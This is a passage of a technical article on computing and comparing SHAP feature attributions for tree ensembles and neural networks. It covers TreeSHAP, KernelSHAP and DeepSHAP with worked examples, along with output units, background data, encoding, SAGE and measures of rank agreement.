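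Recent papers disagree on which value function to use. Jullum and colleagues recommend conditional SHAP for practical use, while Rozenfeld recommends avoiding it when features are correlated. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* keeps marginal SHAP as the default and advises reporting both marginal and conditional SHAP when correlations are strong. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that the value function is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution, and they ask authors to state such assumptions alongside their results.

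For a comparison between model families, reporting both marginal and conditional SHAP values seems the best option, because together they help show how the models differ. Suppose a boosted-tree model and a neural network make similar predictions, and their conditional values are close but their marginal values are far apart. The models then probably differ in which correlated features they use or in how they behave on inputs unlike the data, not in what they have learned about typical rows. If the conditional values are also far apart and the estimation error is small, the models' predictions must differ on the data, and the rows where they differ most are the ones to examine.

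## Computing SHAP values for tree ensembles and neural networks

Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation. With the 24 features of the keratoconus study, evaluating every coalition of features with 100 background rows would take about 1.7 billion model runs to explain a single patient. All practical software therefore uses shortcuts. The fastest ones use a model's internal structure, so they differ between trees and neural networks, and they don't all compute the same quantity. If a researcher uses the fastest explainer for each model, some of the disagreement between the rankings may come from the explainers.

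*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) surveys 24 algorithms. The table below covers four of them, plus Integrated Gradients, a related method for neural networks.

| Explainer | Works on | What it computes | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Trees | A value function of its own | Depends on how the tree is built |
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Trees | Marginal SHAP | None, for the given background rows |
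| KernelSHAP | Any model | Usually marginal SHAP | Random, from sampling coalitions |
| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | An approximation to marginal SHAP | Systematic, from non-linear steps |
| Integrated Gradients | Models with gradients | A relative of the Shapley value | Aims at a different quantity |

### How TreeSHAP handles a partly known row

*Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The data have 2,500 rows and two features, each either low or high. Both features are low in 500 rows and both are high in 1,500, and each of the two mixed combinations has 250 rows. The model outputs 10 when the features match and −5 when they differ, so its average prediction is 7. Tree A computes this function by splitting on x₁ first and then on x₂. The row to explain has both features low,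 so its prediction is 10.

The original version of TreeSHAP, from *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, takes the same branch as the explained row when a split uses a known feature. If the feature is absent, the algorithm goes down both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that went that way, so it doesn't need to fill in a value. Most tree software stores the row counts for these weights with the model.

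When only x₁ is known, the algorithm takes the low branch at the first split, which 750 training rows reached. The next split uses x₂, which is unknown, so the algorithm averages the two leaves by their row counts and gets (500 × 10 − 250 × 5)/750 = 5. When only x₂ is known, the algorithm weights the low branch of the first split by 750/2,500 = 0.3 and the high branch by 0.7. It then follows the low-x₂ branch on each side, which gives 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5. The prediction is 7 when neither feature is known and 10 when both are. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added gives x₁ a SHAP value of ½[(5 − 7) + (10 + 0.5)] = 4.25 and x₂ a value of −1.25.

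With n features, this method would need a separate pass through the tree for each of the 2ⁿ coalitions. TreeSHAP avoids that by sending all the coalitions down the tree together. At each split on a new feature, the coalitions that contain the feature follow the branch that the explained row takes, and those that lack it are divided between the branches in proportion to the number of training rows that went down each. The algorithm keeps a separate tally for each coalition size because the Shapley formula weights a coalition by its size. If a path splits on the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes the feature's earlier update to the tallies before applying the new one.

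At each leaf, the algorithm computes the leaf's contribution to each feature on its path. In tree A, the leaf for two low values is worth 10. The explained row passes the x₁ split towards this leaf with weight 1 when x₁ is known and 0.3 when x₁ is absent, a difference of 0.7. The other feature, x₂, is already known in half the orders and absent in the other half. Its split has weight 1 when x₂ is known and 500/750 when it is absent, which averages to 5/6. The leaf therefore contributes 10 × 0.7 × 5/6 = 5.83 to x₁. The other three leaves contribute −0.58, 2.00 and −3.00, for a total of 4.25, as before.

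For an ensemble, TreeSHAP explains each tree separately and adds up the results, as the additivity axiom allows. The total running time is O(TLD²), where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. The D² arises because a path has at most D features, and removing each from the tally takes up to D steps. For 24 features and trees of depth 6, D² is 36, whereas the number of feature subsets, 2²⁴, is almost 17 million. In a test in the original paper, TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

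### Two trees with the same predictions

Tree B has the same four leaves as tree A but splits on x₂ first. The two trees make the same prediction for every input, yet path-dependent TreeSHAP produces different SHAP values for them.

| | Tree A, path-dependent | Tree B, path-dependent | Either tree, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Value with only x₁ known | 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
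| Value with only x₂ known | −0.5 | 5 | −0.5 |
| Value with both known | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SHAP value of x₁ | 4.25 | −1.25 | 1.5 |
| SHAP value of x₂ | −1.25 | 4.25 | 1.5 |

Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the low value of x₁ a positive attribution in tree A and a negative one in tree B. The table shows why. In tree A, the value for x₁ alone is the average prediction among rows with a low x₁, which is what conditional SHAP uses. The value for x₂ alone is the marginal one, because the counts at the first split include all rows, whatever their x₂. In tree B, the value for x₁ alone is marginal and the value for x₂ alone is conditional. Path-dependent TreeSHAP therefore mixes the two value functions, and the order of the splits determines which feature gets which. True conditional SHAP, like marginal SHAP, would give each feature 1.5.

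Averaging over many rows doesn't fix the problem. Over all 2,500 rows, the mean absolute SHAP values in tree A are 3.26 for x₁ and 2.04 for x₂. In tree B these numbers swap, so each tree has a different top feature. Under marginal SHAP, the two features tie at 2.4. Collecting more data doesn't help either. Liu and colleagues prove that the path-dependent values for this example converge to 4.25 rather than 1.5 as the sample grows.

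An explainer has implementation invariance if it gives the same values to any two models that compute the same function. Marginal and conditional SHAP have this property because they depend only on the model's outputs and the data. Path-dependent TreeSHAP lacks it, but only when features are dependent, because its value function coincides with the marginal one when features are independent.

Although a training algorithm produces only one tree, other trees that compute the same function are still relevant, because a slight change in the training data could lead to one of them instead. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two trees. The function is 2.03 when x₂ is negative. When x₂ is positive, it is 1 if x₁ is negative and 2 if x₁ is positive. One tree splits on x₂ first and the other on x₁ first, and these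 two first splits score almost equally on the usual criteria for choosing a split.

The top feature differs between these trees for the 27% of rows in which x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Filom and colleagues compare signed values, but the order by absolute value also reverses. With their numbers, x₁ and x₂ get −0.49 and −0.25 in the tree that splits on x₂ first, and −0.29 and −0.45 in the other. Marginal SHAP gives x₁ −0.395 and x₂ −0.345 in both trees.

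Path-dependent SHAP values could differ even between tree ensembles that make nearly identical predictions, because their trees have different shapes. By default, XGBoost grows trees level by level, LightGBM grows them leaf by leaf, and CatBoost uses the same split for every node at a given level.

Liu and colleagues fitted XGBoost models to 96 public datasets and decomposed each model into main effects and interactions, the components that add up to SHAP values. They measured each component's average size, using the full training data as the reference. The path-dependent method was off by more than 30% on leading components in 33 of the datasets. These component errors could partly cancel or add up in the SHAP values, but they are large enough to reorder features with similar importance.

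The errors can also change a substantive conclusion. In census data on income, the reference calculation showed a slightly positive interaction between being a husband and being of prime working age, and a near-zero or slightly negative one for wives. The path-dependent method showed no effect for either group.

### TreeSHAP with background data

Interventional TreeSHAP computes marginal SHAP by comparing the explained row with one background row at a time. A mixture of the two rows takes its known features from the explained row and its absent features from the background row. To reach a given leaf, it must satisfy the conditions on every feature along the path. If neither row satisfies the conditions for some feature, no mixture can reach the leaf. Otherwise, let *a* be the number of features whose conditions only the explained row satisfies, and *b* the number whose conditions only the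 background row satisfies. A mixture reaches the leaf exactly when all *a* features are known and all *b* features are absent. Features whose conditions both rows satisfy make no difference.

Shapley's formula is easy to solve for a game this simple. If the leaf's value is c, each of the a features gets

$$c\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}$$

and each of the b features gets

$$-c\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

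The algorithm adds these amounts over all leaves and trees, then averages over the background rows. It doesn't use the training counts, so two trees that compute the same function get the same SHAP values. The result is also exact for the chosen background rows, with no random error from sampling coalitions. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues call this combination "fairly remarkable" for a model that isn't linear.

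The interventional version is slower because its running time grows with the number of background rows as well as the number of explained rows. Liu and colleagues timed a small XGBoost model of 20 trees with 8,000 background rows and 8,000 explained rows. The interventional version took about five minutes, and the path-dependent version took about a tenth of a second. Their own algorithm, FastPD, took just over a second. It processes the background rows once and reuses the results for every explained row, and it gives the same marginal values as the interventional version for the same background.

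People often save time by using few background rows. In the test on 96 datasets, Liu and colleagues found errors above 30% in 18 datasets with 50 background rows and in 9 with 100. They suggest checking whether the results change when the sample grows from 100 to 200 rows. They also report that the Python package shap used at most 100 background rows as of June 2025, so anyone who supplies more should check how many it uses.

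The version of TreeSHAP a researcher gets can depend on which program they call. Recent releases of TreeSHAP default to marginal values, but Liu and colleagues say that XGBoost and LightGBM use the path-dependent version. Two people could therefore explain the same XGBoost model with TreeSHAP and get different rankings. In the shap package, the feature_perturbation option selects the version, and setting it explicitly is safer.

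### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, works on any model because it needs only the model's outputs. It turns the Shapley calculation into a linear regression in which each coalition S is one data point. The predictors are n zeros and ones that record which features are present, and the target is the coalition's value v(S). Lundberg and Lee proved that the fitted coefficients are the SHAP values if each coalition gets the weight

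$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

This weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the regression to fit both exactly. The coefficients therefore always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The regression gives the right answer for the model f = 3a + 2b + 4ab from the first worked example. For the input (1, 1), the coalition values were 3.5 with nothing known, 6 with only a known, 5.5 with only b known and 9 with both known. The two coefficients must add up to 9 − 3.5 = 5.5. Knowing only a raises the value by 2.5 and knowing only b raises it by 2, which together is 1 too little. Both single-feature coalitions have the same weight, so least squares splits the missing 1 equally and gives 3.0 for a and 2.5 for b, the same values as averaging over the two orders.

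With many features, KernelSHAP fits the regression to a sample of coalitions, usually favouring those with large weights. The weights are very uneven. With 24 features, the 48 coalitions that contain either a single feature or all but one have 28% of the finite weight. A few thousand well-chosen coalitions can therefore give a useful estimate, but estimates from different samples will differ.

Chen and colleagues measured this error by running KernelSHAP and three other sampling methods on XGBoost models, for which interventional TreeSHAP gives the exact values. On datasets with 10 and 79 features, a version of KernelSHAP that pairs each sampled coalition with its complement was the most accurate for a given number of samples. With 280 features, adaptive methods, which allocate more samples to features with variable contributions, did better. Adding 100 irrelevant features to the smallest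 dataset also slowed the methods, the adaptive ones least. A number of samples that works for ten features may therefore be much too small for hundreds.

Random error inflates the mean absolute SHAP values used for global rankings, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. Suppose a feature's true SHAP value is zero in every row, and the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The errors average out to zero, but their absolute values average about 0.04, no matter how many rows are explained. If a researcher uses KernelSHAP for a neural network and exact TreeSHAP for a forest, the network will appear to spread some importance over features that hardly matter. This could be mistaken for a real difference between the model families, since networks tend to give every feature some influence.

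Some versions of KernelSHAP reduce the noise with a penalty that shrinks small coefficients to zero, which biases the estimates against features with weak effects. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, found that KernelSHAP matched another sampling method on some images but not on others, and suspected that the package's default penalty was the cause. For comparing rankings, it seems better to turn the penalty off and use more samples.

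### DeepSHAP and gradient methods

DeepSHAP is a fast explainer for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the explained row with one reference row and passes the difference in output backwards through the network, layer by layer. Suppose a neuron's weighted sum of inputs is h for the explained row and h′ for the reference row, and its non-linear function is g. Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, input i gets the credit

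$$\frac{g(h)-g(h')}{h-h'}\;w_i\,(x_i-x_i')$$

where wᵢ is the input's weight and xᵢ and xᵢ′ are its values in the two rows. The fraction is the neuron's average slope between the reference row and the explained row. To explain a whole network, DeepLIFT multiplies slopes and weights along every route from the output back to an input and adds up the results. This takes about as long as one backward pass of ordinary training, and the credits add up to the difference between the two outputs.

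The Rescale rule is exact for a linear network. For other networks it is an approximation, because it divides a neuron's credit among the inputs as if the neuron were linear. A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows the problem:

$$f=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+2.2\,\max(0,\,-x_2)$$

The reference row is (0, 0), with output 0, and the explained row is (2, −1), with output 3.2. In the first neuron, both the sum and the output rise from 0 to 1, so the slope is 1 and the rule gives 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. The second neuron depends only on x₂, so x₂ gets all of its contribution, 2.2. In total, x₁ gets 2.0 and x₂ gets 1.2.

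The exact values also depend on what happens when only one input changes. The output is 2 if only x₁ changes and 2.2 if only x₂ does, so the Shapley values are ½[2 + (3.2 − 2.2)] = 1.5 for x₁ and ½[2.2 + (3.2 − 2)] = 1.7 for x₂. Both methods' attributions sum to 3.2, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The Rescale rule subtracts 1 from x₂'s attribution because x₂ lowers the first neuron's output. But that output can't go below zero, so x₂ doesn't lower it when x₁ is absent.

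DeepLIFT has another rule, RevealCancel, that groups the inputs that push a neuron up separately from those that push it down. It gives the exact answer in this example, but it takes more computation and is still approximate for larger networks. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) explains that such layer-by-layer methods are limited because multiplying together the Shapley values within each layer, even if they are exact, doesn't in general give the Shapley values of the whole network.

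The choice of reference row is another source of error. Lundberg and Lee's original DeepSHAP used the average row, but for a non-linear model this generally doesn't give marginal SHAP values. The average row may also be impossible, such as a patient who is half male. A feature that has the same value in the reference row and the row being explained gets no credit, however much it matters. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, proved that marginal SHAP is the average of the Shapley values computed against each background row in turn, and changed DeepSHAP to average over many rows. DeepLIFT gave too little credit to dark parts of pictures when the reference image was all black. DeepSHAP with 1,000 reference images did not have this problem.

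The Rescale rule introduces error into every comparison with a reference row, and averaging over the rows doesn't remove it, though the errors may partly cancel. DeepSHAP also lacks implementation invariance, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 paper. They recommend DeepSHAP for debugging models and finding ideas to investigate, especially when a model is very large, and suggest slower methods or interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Anyone who compares DeepSHAP values for a network with path-dependent values for a forest is comparing two approximations that each depend on how the model is built.

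Integrated Gradients adds up a network's gradient along a straight line from the reference row to the explained row. The result is the Aumann–Shapley value, an extension of the Shapley value to games with infinitely many tiny players. For the two-neuron network, Integrated Gradients gives the same 2.0 and 1.2 as the Rescale rule. It can't be used to explain both model families, because a tree ensemble's output is flat between split thresholds and so has no useful gradient.

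Ancona and colleagues tested such methods against exact Shapley values, comparing the size of the errors and the order of the features. They trained a network to predict the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features, mostly voice measurements. That was few enough to compute exact values against a reference row of zeros, which took 262,144 network runs for each of 100 people. The fast methods, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, were less accurate than the paper's own method, which passes averages and variances over random coalitions through the network. KernelSHAP and plain sampling eventually became more accurate than the paper's method, but needed many more network runs. Results from one small network don't establish how large the fast methods' errors are in general.

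The evidence for DeepSHAP is mostly about speed and usefulness. In the 2021 paper, it explained a neural network combined with boosted trees about ten times faster than sampling methods did. Removing the pixels with the highest DeepSHAP values also changed the predictions more than removing those with the highest KernelSHAP values. This shows that DeepSHAP found important pixels, but not that its values are close to the exact ones, which a comparison of rankings requires.

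### A procedure for comparing models

To keep differences between explainers from affecting the comparison, a researcher can run one explainer with one value function on every model and check it against an exact method where one exists. KernelSHAP is a natural choice for marginal SHAP because it treats trees and networks the same way. The background rows, explained rows and output units should be the same for all the models.

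The background sample matters as much as the explainer. Chen and colleagues (2019) explained a network's prediction of a 67-year-old man's risk of death. His age and sex were the main reasons for the high prediction when the background was the general population, but they hardly mattered when it was other men over 60. If the software picks a different background sample for each model, or summarises the rows for one model and not for another, the rankings measure importance against different baselines.

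Using the same sample of coalitions for every model also helps. For fixed coalitions, KernelSHAP's estimates are a linear function of the coalition values when the penalty is off. Subtracting one model's estimates from another's therefore gives the same result as running KernelSHAP on the difference between the models' outputs. If the models behave similarly on the artificial rows, most of the sampling error cancels, whereas errors from separate samples would add up.

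Comparing KernelSHAP with interventional TreeSHAP on the tree models shows whether KernelSHAP is using enough samples. TreeSHAP computes exact values for the same background rows, so any difference between the two is KernelSHAP's error. Linear models allow the same check because their marginal SHAP values have an exact formula. If the error is large enough to reorder features of interest, KernelSHAP needs more samples on all the models, not just the one that failed the check.

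Passing this check on trees doesn't guarantee that the estimates for a network are accurate, because the network may have stronger or different interactions. Chen and colleagues knew of no fast, exact method for ordinary deep networks in 2022. With ten features, though, a researcher can evaluate all 1,024 coalitions. With 100 background rows, that takes about 100,000 network runs per explained row, which is easy for a small network. With 24 features, full enumeration is practical only for a few pairs of explained and background rows. Beyond that, a researcher can repeat the calculation with new samples of coalitions and see which positions in the ranking change.

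Path-dependent TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP all produce values that add up to the prediction minus the average prediction by construction, so checking this sum doesn't show that the individual values are right. For methods that use sampling, Chen and colleagues suggest in their survey stopping when further samples are very unlikely to change the order of the features. This suits a comparison of rankings better than stopping once the estimated error falls below a fixed threshold, since the difference between two features' values may be smaller than the threshold.

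DeepSHAP is still useful when a network is too large to run thousands of times per row. The researcher can then also run KernelSHAP on a small random sample of rows and report how far the two rankings differ. A difference between the network and the trees is hard to interpret if it is no larger than the difference between the two explainers on the same network.

The survey also recommends reporting the type of SHAP value, the background data, the estimation method and, for sampling methods, evidence of convergence. That list should also include the software version and any options. A reader can't tell from "We used the shap package" which of these calculations produced the ranking.

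## Putting different models on a common scale

Using the same explainer on every model removes one source of disagreement between feature rankings. Five other settings also have to match, because a difference in any of them can reorder the features even when the models are identical.

| Setting | What can happen if it differs |
|---|---|
| Output units | Features that act at very low or very high risks rank higher in log-odds than in probability |
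| Background data | Each ranking measures importance against a different baseline |
| Rows explained | A feature that matters in one subgroup rises or falls with that subgroup's share of the rows |
| Feature encoding | A variable split into several columns competes as several weaker features |
| Global summary | Different ways of averaging can order the same SHAP values differently |

Sarpong and Commey advise researchers to check the output, the definition of a feature, the value function and the baseline before they report that two methods disagree.

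### Output units

A classifier can express a prediction as a probability p or as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the probability depends on the starting point. The same addition raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises a probability of 1% to only 2.7%.

Suppose feature A matters only in one half of the patients, where it moves the log-odds from −6 to −3, and feature B matters only in the other half, where it moves them from −0.5 to 0.5. Each feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and we explain each half against its own background. A's SHAP value is 1.5 or −1.5 in the first half and zero in the second, so its mean absolute value over all patients is 0.75. On the probability scale, A moves the prediction from 0.25% to 4.7%, while B moves it from 38% to 62%.

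| | Mean absolute SHAP, log-odds | Mean absolute SHAP, probability |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.75 | 0.011 |
| Feature B | 0.25 | 0.061 |

The same model ranks A and B in opposite orders on the odds and probability scales. A multiplies a patient's odds by 20, while B changes the predicted risk by more percentage points. Either could reasonably count as more important.

Log-odds and probabilities are easy to mix by accident. By default, TreeSHAP in the shap package explains a model's raw output. For XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost classifiers, that is the log-odds, because boosting sums the trees' outputs on that scale. For a scikit-learn random forest, it is a probability, because the forest averages the class proportions in its leaves. KernelSHAP explains whatever function the user supplies, usually the predicted probability.

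For a neural network, the units of the SHAP values depend on which layer the user treats as the output. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, explained a network that ended in a sigmoid, which converts log-odds to a probability, so the SHAP values were in units of probability. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied the same explainer to the value before the sigmoid, which gives SHAP values in log-odds.

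The package can convert between units, but the converted values may not match those computed directly in the new unit. KernelSHAP's "logit" option averages the probabilities over the background, then converts the average to log-odds. If two background rows give log-odds of −6 and 0, their average is −3, but the log-odds of their average probability is −1.1. Giving KernelSHAP a function that returns log-odds and leaving the option off is a safer way to match TreeSHAP. When Chen and colleagues rescaled TreeSHAP's log-odds values to probabilities in their 2021 paper, the order of the important features changed. Such rescaling only approximates the SHAP values of the probability, much as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does for a neuron.

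*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) compared Shapley values in log-odds and in probability, using a logistic model with two independent features and a million simulated rows. When one feature had twice the effect of the other, the top feature differed between the two units in 3.5% of rows, or 5.5% when the average prediction was further from 50%. The global order didn't change, but a feature with five times the other's importance in log-odds had 6.4 times its importance in probability. When both effects were very small, the units made no difference. The global order probably held because both features acted on every row in this simulation.

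Kumar and Chandran recommend explaining the output that people will use. Probability is also more practical for comparisons that include a random forest. A forest can predict exactly 0 or 1, where the log-odds are infinite, so using log-odds would require a cut-off that could affect the ranking. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) argues for log-odds. It studies models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95, where the probability has little room to move and SHAP values on the probability scale shrink. KernelSHAP can reuse the same model runs for both units, so reporting both takes little extra computation. If two features swap ranks between the two scales, they probably act at different levels of risk.

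### Background data and explained rows

Yuan and colleagues tested how much a global ranking depends on the background sample. They trained a network on intensive-care records to predict death, then used DeepSHAP to explain its predictions for 13,476 admissions. For each background size, they drew 100 random samples and compared the resulting rankings.

They first split each ranking into quarters and checked whether the same variables fell in each quarter. The average match was 0.87 with 100 background rows and 0.92 with 1,000, where 1 is a perfect match. The exact order was much less stable. The score for whether neighbouring variables stayed adjacent and in the same order was 0.43 with 100 rows and 0.64 with 1,000. The middle of the ranking moved more than the top and bottom. Explaining thousands of admissions didn't average this error away, because all the explanations shared one background.

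Explanations of single predictions can vary even more. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran KernelSHAP five times, each with a different sample of 100 background rows. For a transformer network trained on credit data, the top feature for the same person differed in 43% of pairs of runs. The data had only ten features and KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition, so coalition sampling can't explain the changes. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs. Explanations often varied more for neural networks than for trees, though not on every dataset, so the same background size can leave more error in one model's ranking than in another's.

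Some researchers replace the background with a few cluster centres found by k-means. Repeated runs then agree with each other, but their results may differ from those the full background would give. For a decision tree on the credit data, Hwang and colleagues compared the top three features from k-means centres and from random rows with those from the full background. The difference exceeded a reference level, based on randomly perturbed rankings, in 89% of comparisons for k-means and 6% for random rows.

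Cluster centres can also misrepresent categorical features. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, stored each occupation as a whole number. Averaging these codes can produce a fraction that matches no occupation, so Patel used real rows instead.

A better option for small samples is to choose real rows that together resemble the whole dataset. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) did this with kernel thinning, and often matched the error of random sampling with a third to half as many rows. But when Hwang and colleagues tried it on the credit data, the network's top feature still differed in 32% of pairs of runs. It seems best to use one large sample of real rows for all the models, then repeat the analysis with another sample to see which features change rank.

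The number of rows explained seems to matter less. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared global rankings from 50, 100 and 300 rows with a ranking from up to 600 rows, and found that the ranking was already stable at the small sizes. The choice of rows can matter a lot, however. In the example above, if patients from B's half made up 80% of the explained rows, the log-odds importances would be 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, and B would rank first in both units.

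Researchers can unintentionally change the mix of rows they explain when one model can't handle missing values, as in Lin and Fukuyama's Alzheimer's study. A fair comparison explains only rows that every model can handle.

A feature at the bottom of the ranking may still affect the model on other inputs. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) shows that a low average SHAP value justifies dropping a feature if the SHAP values are computed on rows made by shuffling each column of the data separately. There are better ways to eliminate features, according to the paper.

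### Encoded features

Many models need categories converted to numbers. One-hot encoding gives each level of a category its own column, which is 1 for rows at that level and 0 otherwise. In Patel's census data, occupation would become 15 columns. Some boosting programs accept categories directly, so one model may have a single occupation feature where another has 15 weaker ones.

When a variable is split into several columns, the usual remedy is to add up the columns' SHAP values. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* calls it a common misconception that this sum is the marginal SHAP value of the original variable. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021) make the same point about conditional SHAP in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*. Splitting a variable adds players to the game, which changes how the credit is divided.

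Two trees that give the same output for every possible person can have different SHAP values when a feature is split into one column per category. Suppose both trees output 1 for smokers who live in the north and 0 for everyone else, and we explain a northern smoker against one background row, a southern non-smoker. The first tree checks that the "south" column is 0 before checking that the "north" column is 1. Its output becomes 1 only after smoking, "south" and "north" have all changed, so each gets a third of the credit, and region gets 2/3 when we add its two columns. The second tree checks only the "north" column for region, so region and smoking each get half. The first tree would also give half to each if region were a single feature.

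Amoukou and colleagues recover the right value by treating all the columns of one variable as a single player. Another solution, used by Patel and by Hwang and colleagues, is to make the encoding part of the model, so that the explainer receives only the original variable and replaces the whole category at once. This also prevents artificial rows with two occupations or none.

If a researcher has only the column values, it matters whether they add them before or after taking absolute values. Suppose a categorical feature has three equally common levels, which add 3, 0 and −3 to the output of an additive model with one column per level.

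| Level of the row | SHAP values of the three columns | Sum | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Second | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Third | −1, 0, −2 | −3 | 3 |

Adding the SHAP values first and then taking absolute values gives a mean importance of 2. Taking absolute values first gives 2.67, so another feature with an importance of 2.3 would rank above the category by the first method and below it by the second. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) adds first, and notes that a group's importance can then never exceed the sum of its members' importances. *GRASP* (2026), a method for selecting groups of features, takes absolute values first and then averages over the group, which would give 0.89 here. Adding first is better for comparing models because it lets opposite contributions within a row cancel. In an additive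 model like this one, the sum is also exactly the SHAP value of the original variable.

Grouping a variable's values can also change its rank. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept a model fixed and replaced exact ages with 12 age bands. For one person in a census dataset, age fell from first place to fifth. In some cases its rank changed by as many as 20 places. Merging racial categories could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

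Patel found much smaller changes in rank when banding age in six ways for a fixed random forest. The SHAP value for age changed by more than KernelSHAP's random error every time, but the typical ranking hardly changed and its top three features stayed the same. Patel also proved that banding is equivalent to explaining the original model with banded ages in both the explained row and the background. Large changes in rank therefore seem possible for individuals but not typical. Using the same bands for every model avoids the issue.

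### Shares of the total

Models can produce SHAP values of very different sizes even in the same units. If an overconfident network doubles every log-odds, all its SHAP values double too. Researchers therefore often divide each feature's mean absolute SHAP value by the total for all features in the model, which gives that feature's share. *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* does this before building its consensus ranking, which orders features by their median rank across the three models and breaks ties by average share.

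Dividing each feature's importance by the total doesn't change the order of features within a model or correct for different units. In the earlier example, feature A's share is 75% in log-odds and 16% in probability. With the shap package's default settings, a comparison of logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost would mix log-odds and probabilities.

Shares also don't show how much a model's predictions vary. A model with importances of 0.20 and 0.05 has the same shares as one with 0.02 and 0.005, although the second gives nearly everyone the same prediction.

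A feature's share also depends on the importance assigned to the other features. Suppose one feature has an importance of 0.8 and 20 others have no effect, but sampling error gives each of those 20 an importance of 0.04. The first feature's share falls from 100% to 50%. Reporting the total importance and each model's accuracy alongside the shares makes these problems easier to spot.

### SAGE and predictive performance

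Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a global measure called SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). SHAP divides a prediction among the features, while SAGE divides the model's predictive performance. Its value function is

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr]$$

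where Y is the actual outcome, ℓ is a loss function such as squared error, f_S is the model's average output given the features in S, and f_∅ is its average prediction. So v(S) is the reduction in loss from knowing the features in S, and SAGE applies the Shapley formula to it.

The two measures can disagree about a feature whose effect the model overestimates. Suppose a and b are independent features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1. In the training data, the outcome happens to follow 2a + b plus noise, and the model learns f = 2a + b. In the wider population, the outcome follows 2a + 0.5b plus noise.

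| | Feature a | Feature b |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, training or new rows | 2 | 1 |
| SAGE with squared error, training rows | 4 | 1 |
| SAGE with squared error, new rows | 4 | 0 |

On new rows, apart from the noise, the prediction misses by 0.5 in one direction without b and by 0.5 in the other direction with it, so b brings no improvement. SHAP values don't reflect this because their calculation never uses the outcomes. If b had no real effect, its SAGE value on new rows would be −1, since using it would make the predictions worse. SAGE needs held-out rows because on training rows it also assigns importance to overfitted features.

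SAGE also puts different models on a common scale. If researchers use the same loss function and the same test rows, each model's values add up to its improvement over always predicting its own average. A model that has learned nothing useful gets a total near zero or below, whereas percentage shares would still add up to 100%. With squared error, though, a feature with twice the effect of another gets four times the SAGE value, as feature a would compared with feature b if the training pattern were real.

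Covert and colleagues defined SAGE with the conditional distribution of the absent features, but their algorithm samples them from the marginal distribution. It therefore evaluates models on off-distribution inputs, as marginal SHAP does, and its results depend on the background sample. The algorithm also estimates its sampling error and can stop when the largest standard error is, for example, 1% of the range of the estimated SAGE values.

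When a feature's importance differs between a network and a forest, SAGE values computed on held-out rows can help explain why. If the feature has a high mean absolute SHAP value in the network but a SAGE value near zero, it changes the network's predictions without making them more accurate.

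## Measuring how far the rankings agree

Once the explainer, output units, background data, explained rows and encoding match, any difference between two rankings comes from the models or from sampling error. The apparent size of that difference depends on the measure of agreement.

### Three measures

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. If the positions of feature i in the two rankings differ by dᵢ, and there are n features, the correlation is

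$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 on average for unrelated ones, and −1 when one ranking reverses the other.

Top-k overlap compares only the k highest-ranked features in each list, regardless of their order. It is the number of features the two top-k lists share divided by the number that appear in either. With k = 5, sharing three features gives 3/7 = 0.43, and sharing four gives 4/6 = 0.67.

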